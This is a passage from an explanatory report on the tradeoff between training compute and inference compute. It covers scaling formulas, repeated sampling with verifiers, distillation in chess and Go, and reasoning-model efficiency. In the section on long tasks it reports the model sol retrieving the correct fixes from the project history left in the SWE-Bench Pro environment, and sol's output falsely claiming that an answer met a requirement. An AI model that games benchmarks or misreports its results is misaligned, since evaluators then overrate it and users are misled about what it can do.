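Longer reasoning also takes more time, and extra hardware only partly helps because a model generates its tokens one after another. In *Are We Scaling the Right Thing?*, Zhao, Lv and colleagues (2025) split a 14-billion-parameter model across four GPUs, and it ran only 1.7 times faster on average. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ran slower on several GPUs than on one.

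### Tasks that resist the trade

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that gains from inference compute depend on the task and on the method of search or checking. Reasoning can combine what a model learned in training, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't deduce. Snell and colleagues chose mathematics because they expected inference compute to help most when a model already has the basic knowledge.

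OpenAI's first results for o1 fit this explanation. On AIME, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, an ordinary model. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it beat GPT-4o's 88% by only a few points. MMLU left less room for improvement, but o1's gains also differed between physics and biology on GPQA Diamond, where GPT-4o had similar scores in both. The physics score rose from about 60% to 93%, but the biology score rose only from 62% to 69%. Biology questions may depend more on recall, although OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the difference.

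Models can still invent facts at maximum reasoning effort. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test by Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.6 sol had a hallucination rate of 92% at that setting. GPT-6 Astra lowered the rate to 51% and answered slightly more questions correctly, so the improvement came with a new model. An agent that can search the web relies less on its memory, but the knowledge it finds comes from work that other people did earlier.

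Extra reasoning also helps less when there is no way to check the answer. In experiments by Snell and colleagues, a model that kept revising turned about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to choose among the versions by majority vote or with a verifier. On AIME, o1's score rose from 74% with one attempt to 93% when OpenAI drew 1,000 answers and ranked them with a learned scoring function.

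Sun and colleagues found that checking gave agents a similar benefit. They ran each task at the lowest effort and retried it at the highest only if the result failed an outside test. On Terminal-Bench, sol's success rate was 89% with this method, compared with 83% when it always used the highest effort, and the cost was 17% lower. The models' own checking was less reliable. On one task, sol's low-effort run passed, but its highest-effort output wrongly stated that the answer met a numerical requirement.

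When OpenAI asked people to compare answers from o1-preview, an early version of o1, with answers from GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it for some language tasks. Most of the benchmarks used to measure exchange rates between training and inference compute have answers that a program can check. The rates therefore probably overstate the value of inference compute for the many kinds of work that a program can't check, such as essays, advice and strategy.

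Long tasks give the most uneven results. On Terminal-Bench, sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort. At extra-high effort it solved 73, gaining five tasks and losing eight. Inkling, an open model from Thinking Machines Lab, did best with reasoning switched off. Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per setting, so some of the reversals are due to chance. But they also cite a separate project, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, in which higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs.

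Some apparent gains on long tasks come from finding the answer rather than working it out. The original version of SWE-Bench Pro left each software project's history, including the correct repair, on the agent's computer. Between low and extra-high effort, the share of tasks in which the model sol looked up the repair rose from 16% to 75%, and its success rate rose from 61% to 77%. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, sol solved 59% of tasks at both settings. Kimi K3, an open model, still improved with more effort, from 55% at low to 71% at maximum.

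A new model can do much better on long tasks where more effort from the old one helps little. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer version of the test, Artificial Analysis scores GPT-6 Astra at 59% and GPT-5.6 sol at 40%. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models work in ordinary computer programs, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra completes 72.6% of the work in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 sol completes 65.7% in about 75 minutes.

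## Dividing a fixed budget between training and inference

A developer planning a new model has to choose its size, the amount of training text and the number of attempts at each question before the model can be benchmarked. Several researchers have built formulas to predict the best choice. The predicted choice depends largely on how many questions people will ask and how reliably someone can check the model's answers.

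### The Chinchilla formula

Most of these formulas extend one that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. It takes its name from Chinchilla, the language model they trained with its help. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token of text, so a lower loss is better. From more than 400 training runs, Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that

L = E + A / Nᵅ + B / Dᵝ.

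Here L is the loss, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants. A / Nᵅ is the loss from having too small a model, and B / Dᵝ is the loss from having too little training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict text perfectly. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the published constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

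Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed training budget a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. As the budget grows, loss is lowest when model size and the amount of text increase at about the same rate. With ten times more compute, each therefore grows by a factor of about 3.2. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per weight.

The rule ignores the compute needed to run the model after training. Developers who want to reduce that compute train small models on far more text than it recommends. Researchers call this overtraining, although the extra text still improves the model. Meta trained the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

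### Many attempts by a small model

A small model also uses little enough compute to try a question many times. A model with N weights takes about 2N FLOP to generate each token, so k attempts take about 2Nk FLOP per token of answer length. A budget of 140 billion FLOP per token of answer length allows one attempt by a model with 70 billion weights or 70 attempts by a model with 1 billion.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

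pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose the small model has a 2% chance of solving any problem on one attempt. Its pass@70 is then 1 − 0.98⁷⁰, or about 76%. Now suppose it has a 4% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Its pass@70 is then about 94% on the first half and zero on the other, or 47% overall. A large model that solves 60% of the problems on its single attempt would solve fewer than the small model in the first case and more in the second, even though the small model's average success rate per attempt is 2% in both.

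The gap is just as wide in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the model solved a problem 27% of the time. If all the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved 96% of them within ten attempts. The measured success rates give only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. Adding a second model may not help much either, because Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems, with a correlation of 0.80 between the two models' success rates.

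### Choosing a model for repeated attempts

Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, combined pass@k with the Chinchilla formula. They set one budget for training and another for answering each question, then used two methods to look for the best combination of N, D and k.

One version predicts loss by adding a term G / kᵞ to the Chinchilla formula, where G and γ are constants and k is the number of attempts, so more attempts lower the loss. With an inference budget of C, the model can make k = C / 2N attempts, and the new term becomes G × (2N / C)ᵞ. This term grows with N because a larger model can make fewer attempts within the same budget. The best model is therefore smaller than under the Chinchilla rule, and the compute saved on size is used to train it on more text.

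The other version predicts accuracy by converting the Chinchilla loss into an average success rate. It then models the success rates of individual questions around that average with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Both the average and the spread can change with training. Averaging pass@k over the whole distribution avoids the mistake in the example above, where using the 2% average alone would have given 76% instead of 47%.

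Roberts and colleagues fitted both versions to 106 saved models with 5 million to 901 million weights. They tested the models on eight tasks, including science questions, simple arithmetic and predicting the last word of a passage. Under both versions, the best use of the budget was to train a much smaller model on much more text, and this shift was larger under the accuracy version.

The trained models also support this result. On the last-word task, with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 billion FLOP per token for inference, the best model under the Chinchilla approach had 455 million weights and scored 27%. A model with 37 million weights scored 50%. The smaller model was trained on about 3,100 tokens per weight, compared with about 21 for the larger one, and the inference budget allowed it 27 attempts instead of two. Overtrained models scored higher on all eight tasks, though some scores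 were tiny, such as 0.14% against 0.07% on an elementary science exam.

To check their forecasts, the researchers refitted both versions without the 21 overtrained models and predicted how those models would perform. The loss version was off by 2.8% on average and the accuracy version by 8.4%, and both somewhat overestimated performance. Overtrained models still led after further training on specific tasks, but by slightly less, which fits earlier evidence that they are harder to fine-tune.

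Every model in these experiments had fewer than a billion weights, far fewer than a leading language model, and the forecasts extend to training runs about 390,000 times larger than the largest one tested. The researchers calculated success from the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, and counted a question as solved if any attempt would have been right. They left out the compute needed to find the correct attempt and the chance of choosing a wrong one.

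The 6ND compute estimate also covers only pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used a fitted formula to divide training budgets of 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget, while the amount of pretraining text stayed close to the Chinchilla rule. Roberts and colleagues depart from that rule because they budget for repeated attempts, which this calculation leaves out.

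### When to stop training and start sampling

Roberts and colleagues set the two budgets separately, so their formulas don't show how much compute to move from one to the other. Noam Levi's *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* divides a single budget between training examples and attempts, using a model simple enough to solve mathematically.

In Levi's model, every question involves some chance, some much more than others, and an attempt succeeds if it lands close enough to the target. After many attempts, the share of questions still unsolved is roughly proportional to 1 / kᵇ, where k is the number of attempts. Making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share in half if b is 0.3, and to a tenth if b is 1.

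Two things limit b: the number of inherently hard questions, which training cannot change, and the model's own error. A poorly trained model makes such large errors that even moderately difficult questions behave like the hardest ones. More training examples reduce this error, so b rises until only the difficulty of the questions limits it. Further training still reduces the share of questions left unsolved, but it no longer makes extra attempts more effective.

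The best plan is therefore to train until b is close to its limit and then spend more on attempts. The loss version of the formula by Roberts and colleagues treats γ as fixed, so it omits the effect of training on b. Their accuracy version includes this effect.

Levi tested the prediction by training a language model on between 10 and 6,309 solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, written by a much larger model. As the number of solutions grew, b rose and then levelled off. An image classifier showed the same pattern.

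The mathematics covers only a system in which training adjusts the final layer of a network, and it treats question difficulty as fixed. Levi acknowledges that a stronger language model may make the whole task simpler, which would raise the limit on b. When b levels off, a developer therefore knows to stop training that particular model, but a larger or better-designed one might still gain more from each attempt.

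### What a bad verifier changes

Levi also assumes a perfect verifier. Without one, a system can produce the right answer and still submit a wrong one. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that, with enough attempts, models solved nearly every problem at least once. But the usual ways of choosing an answer, such as a majority vote or a learned scoring model, stopped improving before 100 attempts. In Iyengar's MATH example, at least one attempt was eventually right on 98% of the problems, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

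Iyengar derives an exact formula for a system that picks at random among the answers its verifier accepts. Let a be the chance that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the chance that the verifier accepts it at all, right or wrong. After k attempts on one problem, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are right. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as k grows. The product therefore can't exceed the first factor, however many attempts are made. The table applies the formula to problems of equal difficulty, with a verifier that accepts every right answer.

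| Share of wrong answers accepted | Success with 70 attempts, p = 2% | Ceiling, p = 2% | Ceiling, p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 59% | 67% | 96% |
| 10% | 17% | 17% | 71% |

With a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in ten, the 1-billion-weight model answers at most 17% of questions correctly, even with unlimited inference compute. Training that raises its success rate per attempt from 2% to 20% raises this limit to 71%. When the verifier is weak, the best split therefore gives more of the budget to training.

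The verifier's mistakes do little damage when there are few attempts. The loss is at most the number of attempts times the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, so five attempts with a 1% error rate lose at most five percentage points. With many attempts, running more checks may not solve the problem, because verifiers tend to make the same mistakes. On a set of MATH problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight language-model judges.

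In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling in programming. They had models write short programs until one passed a basic set of tests, then checked that program with a much more thorough set. Weaker models were more likely to write programs that passed the basic tests but were wrong. For some of them, even unlimited attempts would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers also penalized wrong programs, since a hidden bug can do more harm than a missing program. With this penalty, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and zero for some weak models.

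A proof checker avoids this limit because it never accepts a false proof. If it rejects a valid one, the system can generate another. Repeated attempts can therefore replace much more training in formal mathematics than in programming tasks checked by incomplete tests.

More attempts can make results worse if the system always submits the highest-scoring answer. Halder and Pehlevan (2026) show why in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, using a mathematical model in which the answers are numbers. A trained system makes k guesses, and a judge scores each one by its distance from the judge's estimate of the right answer. The system then favours the guesses with the highest scores.

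If the judge is close to the truth, the error keeps falling as the number of guesses, k, grows. With a perfect judge and a system that always picks the top-scoring guess, the error eventually falls in proportion to 1/k². This is because the nearest of k random guesses tends to land about 1/k away from the target, and the error is the square of that distance. Doubling k then cuts the error to a quarter. If there is already enough training data, this reduces the error much more than doubling the data would. The advantage shrinks as the task becomes noisier.

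If the judge is far from the truth, the error falls at first and then rises as the number of guesses grows, because the top-scoring guess among a few is usually fairly sensible, but among many it is the one that best matches the judge's mistake. Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar turning point when one small language model judged another's answers to school mathematics problems. With a stronger judge that checked every step of the reasoning, errors kept falling almost without interruption. They describe these tests as qualitative support for the theory, which doesn't predict the best number of attempts for a real language model.

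### How much people will use the model

The total cost of inference also depends on how many questions the model answers during its lifetime. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the quality of the model instead of the budget. They looked for the values of N and D that reach a given loss with the least total compute,

6ND + 2NT,

where T is the number of tokens the model will process for its users. Since N appears in both terms, heavy use favours a smaller model with more training.

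Suppose a developer expects 2 trillion tokens of use and wants the quality of a 13-billion-weight model trained by the Chinchilla rule. Training a 7-billion-weight model on more text instead reduces total compute by 17%. The smaller model saves 2.4 × 10²² FLOP on inference and needs about 0.7 × 10²² more for training. If the developer expects 10 trillion tokens of use and wants the quality of a 30-billion-weight model, training a 13.6-billion-weight model on 2.84 times as much text saves 28%. With very light use, the Chinchilla rule is close to the best choice.

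Savings in money can be much larger than savings in FLOP because chips work less efficiently when generating text than during training. Sardana and colleagues assume that chips reach 50% of their maximum speed in training but only 1% when generating text. At 2 trillion tokens of use, a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model takes only 1.3% more FLOP than the model of the same quality that needs the fewest, but it costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

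The calculation assumes that the developer can estimate demand before training and won't run out of fresh text. It also assumes that the Chinchilla formula holds for unusually long training runs. To test this, the researchers trained 47 models, some on as many as 10,000 tokens per weight. The loss kept falling, but formulas fitted only to ordinary training runs overestimated the benefit of extra text. The savings of 17% and 28% use the original Chinchilla constants, so they are probably somewhat too high.

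Sardana and colleagues count every question a model receives but allow only one answer to each. Roberts and colleagues allow many answers per question, without accounting for the number of questions. Both calculations favour small models trained for a long time. They would give different results for a developer choosing how many answers to allow, because each extra answer adds to the compute used on every question.

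### The case for equal spending

Ege Erdil, writing for Epoch AI, used the exchange rate between training and inference compute to reach a simpler rule. If a company uses much more compute for one than the other, it can save compute by moving towards an even split. Suppose it uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times more training would allow ten times less inference at the same quality. It could then use 10 units for each, or 20 in total instead of 101.

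The rule also covers other exchange rates. If *T* is training compute, *I* is total inference compute and the exchange rate is 10ᵃ, then cutting training by a small fraction raises the inference needed by *a* times that fraction. Total compute is lowest when the saving and the increase are equal, so *T* = *a* × *I*, and training should get *a* / (*a* + 1) of the budget. An exchange rate of 10 gives 50%, the rate of 15 from Hex gives 54%, and a rate of 100 gives 67%. Even large errors in the exchange rate change the best split only modestly.

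The rate at which training compute can be traded for inference compute depends on the technique. Erdil reproduces Villalobos and Atkinson's estimates of how far each technique can trade one for the other. The last column applies Erdil's rule to each technique's average rate over that range.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Best training share |
|---|---|---|---|
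| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times | 5 times | 37% |
| Tree search | 40 times | 40 times | 50% |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 10 times | 28 times | 59% |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | 67% |

When checking an answer takes little compute, repeated attempts can replace training over a much wider range, but the best share of the budget for training is still between about a third and two-thirds for every technique.

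Erdil's rule applies only if the company can still trade training compute for inference compute, or the reverse, at a steady rate. It fails when this tradeoff reaches a plateau. If a company has already used every known way to save on inference and demand keeps growing, inference will take up most of its compute. Erdil also assumes, as Sardana and colleagues do, that the company knows the demand in advance.

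Actual spending gives the prediction some support. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after devoting a larger share to R&D in 2024. Figures Epoch AI compiled from press reports suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Two Chinese companies were much further from an even split. MiniMax spent $142 million on R&D compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million in the first half of the year. Young companies may be training models for customers they expect to gain later.

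R&D also covers much more than training a finished model. According to Epoch AI, final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Most of OpenAI's R&D compute that year went to research and experiments. If final training runs took a similar share in 2025, OpenAI used about ten times more compute for inference than for those runs. Whether its spending fits Erdil's rule therefore depends on whether experiments count as training. Experiments help produce the finished model, but many are meant to find better algorithms, which can reduce the compute needed for both training and inference.

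## Learning to answer without searching

Before releasing a model, a developer can use compute to solve practice problems slowly, so that a network can learn to solve similar problems quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call the general idea amortized inference. "Amortized" means that the initial compute is spread over many later uses. "Inference" here means working out what is probably true from observations, which is an older meaning than running a trained model.

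Many standard inference methods are memoryless. They treat every question as new, so they repeat all the work when asked the same question twice. Amortized inference reuses earlier work, even when the new question is only related to an earlier one.

People seem to reuse their reasoning in this way. Gershman and Goodman told 146 volunteers about a chain of command in which an enemy was bribing officers. An officer had a 70% chance of defecting if their superior had defected, and a 30% chance if the superior had stayed loyal. The volunteers then judged who had probably defected. One hard question contained an easier one as an intermediate step. When the easier question came first, people's answers to the two questions were weakly correlated (0.28). When it came later, the correlation disappeared. In a second experiment, people answered the hard question faster if they had already seen the easier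 one.

### From solved cases to a function

Reusing a stored answer works only if the new question contains an old one. A more general approach is to solve many cases and then fit a function that maps a case directly to its solution. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) proposed doing computation in advance so that a system could answer a wide range of questions quickly.

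Square roots give a simple example. A slow method starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the guess and the number divided by the guess. Every number needs its own series of steps. An amortized method first uses the slow one to find the roots of many numbers between 1 and 4, then fits a straight line to the results. The line with the smallest maximum error is about

√x ≈ 0.708 + x / 3.

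Between 1 and 4, the formula is never off by more than 0.042. From then on, one division and one addition approximate the root of any number in that range, including numbers that were not among the examples.

A neural network can do the same for much more complicated questions, with millions of weights in place of the line's two constants. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman, 2016) contrasts this with fitting a separate solution to every case. Fitting a case x separately means searching for the solution z with the highest score S(z, x). The amortized method searches for one set of weights w that makes the network's output f(x; w) score well on average across many training cases. It can then answer a new case by running the network once.

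### The amortization gap

Sharing one set of weights among all cases usually costs some accuracy. The loss on a case x is the amortization gap,

gap = S(z\*, x) − S(f(x; w), x),

where z\* is the best solution that a separate fit could find for that case.

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, measured this gap in image models. One network, the encoder, estimates the hidden factors behind an image, and another turns such factors back into an image. The researchers compared the encoder's estimates with the best ones they could find by optimizing for each image separately. This optimization took at least 1,000 steps per image, so they ran it on only 1,000 images from each of two simple datasets and 100 from a harder one.

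The encoder's estimates were imperfect because all images shared one encoder and because the estimates were restricted to a simple mathematical form. Sharing accounted for 48% of the total loss on handwritten digits, 58% on pictures of clothing and 72% on small colour photographs, so it mattered more as the images became harder to model. A larger encoder reduced the gap on clothing by about a quarter. However, encoders also tended to overfit, doing better on the training images than on new ones. The review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) also explains that a network that is too small widens the gap, while one that is too flexible generalizes badly.

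The gap grows on unfamiliar cases because training adjusts the function only where there are examples. The straight line above puts the square root of 100 at about 34, while the slow method would still reach 10 because it works from the number itself. The line's output doesn't show that 100 is outside the range where the line works. *Model of Models* (2026) found this problem in networks and describes it as "confident wrongness, not abstention".

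Enlarging the network may not help with unfamiliar cases. In a test reported in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), a larger encoder was nearly perfect on combinations of hidden factors from its training data, but completely wrong on a new combination because it matched every example to a combination from training. In the same study, methods that solved each case separately became nearly perfect once they had enough measurements.

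Solving each case separately isn't always more reliable, though. *Model of Models* also tested networks on waves taller than any in the training data. The amortized system's error rose about tenfold with each step beyond the training range, but it stayed 30 to 250 times smaller than the error of a method that retuned a network for every wave. On the tallest waves, the retuning method's calculations broke down.

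A system can also use an amortized answer as a starting point and refine it. The line puts the square root of 2 at 1.375, and a single averaging step improves this to 1.4148, against a true value of 1.4142. *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps* (2026) used a network to guess the rules behind a fractal image, then refined the guess. This gave better results than refining a random guess, even when the random guess had twice the refinement budget. On unfamiliar images, it matched the average accuracy of a leading method that optimizes each image separately. It failed less often than that method, but the leading method got closer on most images.

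### A chess network trained on Stockfish

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) is the largest test of amortization in chess. It used 10 million games from the website Lichess, which contained about 530 million different positions. For every legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated the chance of winning, which produced 15.3 billion move evaluations.

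The researchers then trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, to predict these evaluations. The largest had 270 million weights. To choose a move, the program runs the network once for each legal move and picks the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without examining the opponent's replies.

In a tournament between programs, the ratings were:

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
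|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 270 million weights | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move (the teacher) | not tested | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | not tested | 2935 |
| AlphaZero, choosing by move probabilities | 1777 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, choosing by position values | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by move probabilities | 2292 | 2858 |
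| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by position values | 2418 | 2858 |

AlphaZero and Leela each have a single rating with search because their searches use both kinds of prediction. The searches ran 400 simulations (passes down the tree) per move.

The transformer was 412 points weaker than its teacher, which gives it an expected score of about 9% against the teacher. Search added a similar amount to the other two programs, 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela, measured against the better of each program's two ways of playing without search. Ruoss and colleagues could not tell whether closing the gap would take a larger network or a new design.

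The transformer's rating depended heavily on its opponents. In fast games on Lichess it reached 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. Humans may resign lost positions that a program would play out, and programs may punish the transformer's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups also rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

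The program also used a little search. In overwhelmingly good positions, the network gave several moves almost the same high score, and the program could switch between winning plans without finishing the game. So if the five best moves all scored above 99%, the program used Stockfish to confirm the scores and choose among those moves.

### The cost of the lessons

Labelling the positions took 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years if Stockfish had evaluated one move at a time. Stockfish needs about 1.5 seconds to evaluate the roughly 30 legal moves in a position and choose one. In the labelling time, it could have played about 510 million moves, enough for one side of nearly 13 million forty-move games.

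That number is close to the 530 million positions in the training data because labelling a position takes the teacher as much work as playing one move. Suppose the teacher labels m positions at a cost of s each, and the finished network costs q per move. The network makes up for the labelling after

n = m × s / (s − q)

moves. If q is much smaller than s, then n is close to m. Preparation of this kind therefore pays once the network has answered about as many questions as it had examples, however slow the teacher was.

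The formula leaves out the compute used to train the network. At 6 FLOP per weight for each token, training the largest transformer took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. The formula also assumes that the network takes less compute to run than the search it replaces. Ruoss and colleagues call their models impractically slow, so this network would do badly in a computer tournament with limited compute. The network also plays worse than its teacher, so the comparison isn't at equal performance.

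A better design can greatly reduce the compute per move. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, built a 243-million-weight transformer whose design reflects how chess pieces move. It chooses a move in a single run and reached 2347 on the same scale, with about a thirtieth of the compute of the largest model by Ruoss and colleagues.

Their network, too, gets much of its strength from earlier search. It learned from 500 million games that an older network had played against itself, searching 600 nodes per move. At about 200 positions per game, those games took about 60 trillion runs of the older network. The new network trained on about 15 billion positions, counting repeats. Generating the games therefore used hundreds of times more compute than training the new network.

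### Why this is not memorization

A network could in principle do well by storing the answers to its training examples. To check for this, Ruoss and colleagues counted how many test positions had appeared in training. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 chess puzzles had appeared, yet the network solved 95.4% of all the puzzles, getting every move right. In ordinary games the overlap was 14.7%, mostly in openings, where players often follow the same moves.

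The network is also too small to store every answer separately. Each label is one of 128 bands for the chance of winning, which takes 7 bits, so 15.3 billion labels would fill about 13 gigabytes even without the positions they belong to. The whole network takes up about 1 gigabyte at 32 bits per weight.

The larger networks overfit when trained on only 10,000 games. With 100,000 games or more, this problem disappeared, and the larger networks solved more puzzles than the smaller ones.

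Another experiment suggests that the network calculates in steps. Ruoss and colleagues varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. The 2-layer network solved 55% of a set of puzzles and the 4-layer network solved 41%, while the networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers each solved about 80%. A network applies its layers one after another, so more layers allow a longer chain of calculation. The length of that chain is still fixed for each network, whereas Stockfish can search longer on difficult positions.

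### Searching, learning and searching again

A network that only copies a teacher is unlikely to become much stronger than the teacher. But the network can make the teacher stronger by guiding its search, and then learn from the improved results. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, call this cycle expert iteration, with a tree search as the expert and a network as the apprentice.

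AlphaZero, the method Jones used in Hex, follows much the same cycle. Search is far slower than running the network, so most of the computing time goes into producing the expert's moves.

In one round of training on the game Hex, Anthony and colleagues used 400,000 positions to train a network to copy a plain search, which simulated 10,000 games per move and used no network. The trained network matched the search without looking ahead, winning 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by the network won 97% of games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

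Guidance from the network added about 600 Elo points, while doubling the number of simulations added about 42. If every further doubling also added 42 points, search without the network would need more than 14 doublings to catch up, or roughly 20,000 times as many simulations. The network made each simulation take only about twice as long.

The network also became stronger when it learned from more of the search result. The researchers trained one network to predict only the move the search chose, and another to predict the share of simulations the search gave to each move. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on the shares was 50 Elo stronger. The shares show which other moves were nearly as good, so the network learned to avoid the most damaging mistakes.

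### AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind used the same cycle to train its Go program AlphaGo Zero, starting from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe two training runs in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. In the shorter run, the program played 4.9 million games against itself over three days, with 1,600 simulations per move. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0.

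The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero's self-taught network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero's training targets improved whenever its network did, unlike the fixed set of human games that the other network learned to copy.

The longer run took 40 days and 29 million games and used a larger network. With 5 seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185 Elo. Without search, playing the move its network rated most probable, it reached 3,055.

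Two years earlier, AlphaGo Fan had beaten the European champion using a search spread across many machines with 176 graphics processors in total. It was rated 3,144 in the same comparison. The new network therefore nearly matched AlphaGo Fan while running only once per move, although adding search made the network 2,130 points stronger.

### When no one can score the answer

The training cycle depends on each game of Go having a definite winner. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a similar cycle, called iterated amplification, for questions that nobody can score directly, such as how to design a transit system.

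A person splits a hard question into easier ones, has copies of an AI system answer them, and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this step amplification, because the person and the copies together can solve problems that a single copy cannot. The system is then trained to give the combined answer directly, a step now usually called distillation. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes one version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate a person who answers questions with M's help.

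Each round builds on the last, so no round has to work through a whole tree of subquestions. Suppose someone shuffles 64 cards in the same way 64 times and asks where a certain card ends up. This question splits into two about 32 shuffles, each of those into two about 16, and so on. A system starting from scratch would have to answer 64 questions about a single shuffle. But a system that has already learned to answer questions about 32 shuffles needs only two answers to produce a training example about 64 shuffles.

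Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five artificial tasks, including one with repeated shuffles of this kind. The system learned them almost as quickly as when trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas training directly on correct answers took tens of millions.

A simple program did the splitting in these tests, so they don't show whether people can usefully split real questions, such as those about economic policy. The method also passes on any mistakes people make when combining the parts, because there is no outside score to correct them.

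### Distilling language models

A reasoning model can serve as the slow teacher for another language model. The student can train on the teacher's full chains of thought, often called reasoning traces, and learn to reason in a similar way. A smaller student uses less compute per token, but it may still need thousands of tokens to answer. Training on short answers instead can reduce that number, and is closer to the amortization in chess.

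Reasoning traces often contain far more text than the answer needs. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) surveys research from 2025 and 2026 in which some reasoning models wrote up to 3.3 times as many tokens as others of the same size and similar accuracy. Small distilled models were especially verbose. Across 25 models, the amount of unnecessary text varied about ninefold and was only weakly related to model size.

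In the paper, researchers at DatologyAI, a company that selects and prepares training data, trained models on short, correct answers to questions about images. Their model with 4 billion weights averaged about 30 tokens per answer and got 69.1% of the questions right across 20 benchmarks. Qwen3.5-4B, a reasoning model of the same size, averaged 1,284 tokens and got 70.4% right. The reasoning model used 35 times as much inference compute per correct answer.

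Because the two models had different training data, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of brevity. The researchers also trained a control model of the same size on the original, unselected data. The model trained on the selected data was 14.2 percentage points more accurate than the control and used 2.3 times less compute per correct answer. DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so it has an interest in the result.

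Long reasoning still had advantages. The researchers divided the benchmarks into eight groups of skills and compared the models on each, accounting for answer length. Among models with 2 billion weights, the reasoning model did better in four groups. Among those with 4 billion, the reasoning model did better in one group and the short-answer model did better in four. The two 4-billion-weight models also got different questions right, so the short-answer model had not simply learned to do the same reasoning in fewer words.

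Developers could also repeat the process, as in Go. In the cycle Ord describes, they let an ordinary model such as GPT-4o reason at length, then train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning. The next round starts from that new model. By October 2025, Ord had not seen a laboratory use the full cycle successfully with language models. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have used many runs of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3. This would be one step of such a cycle, though o3 still reasoned at length.

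The average output of reasoning models grew about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI figures cited in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*. This growth isn't evidence that developers were training models to do without long reasoning. When a newer model needs fewer tokens for the same result, the cause could be distillation, a larger model or a better training method.

### Where the cycle stalls

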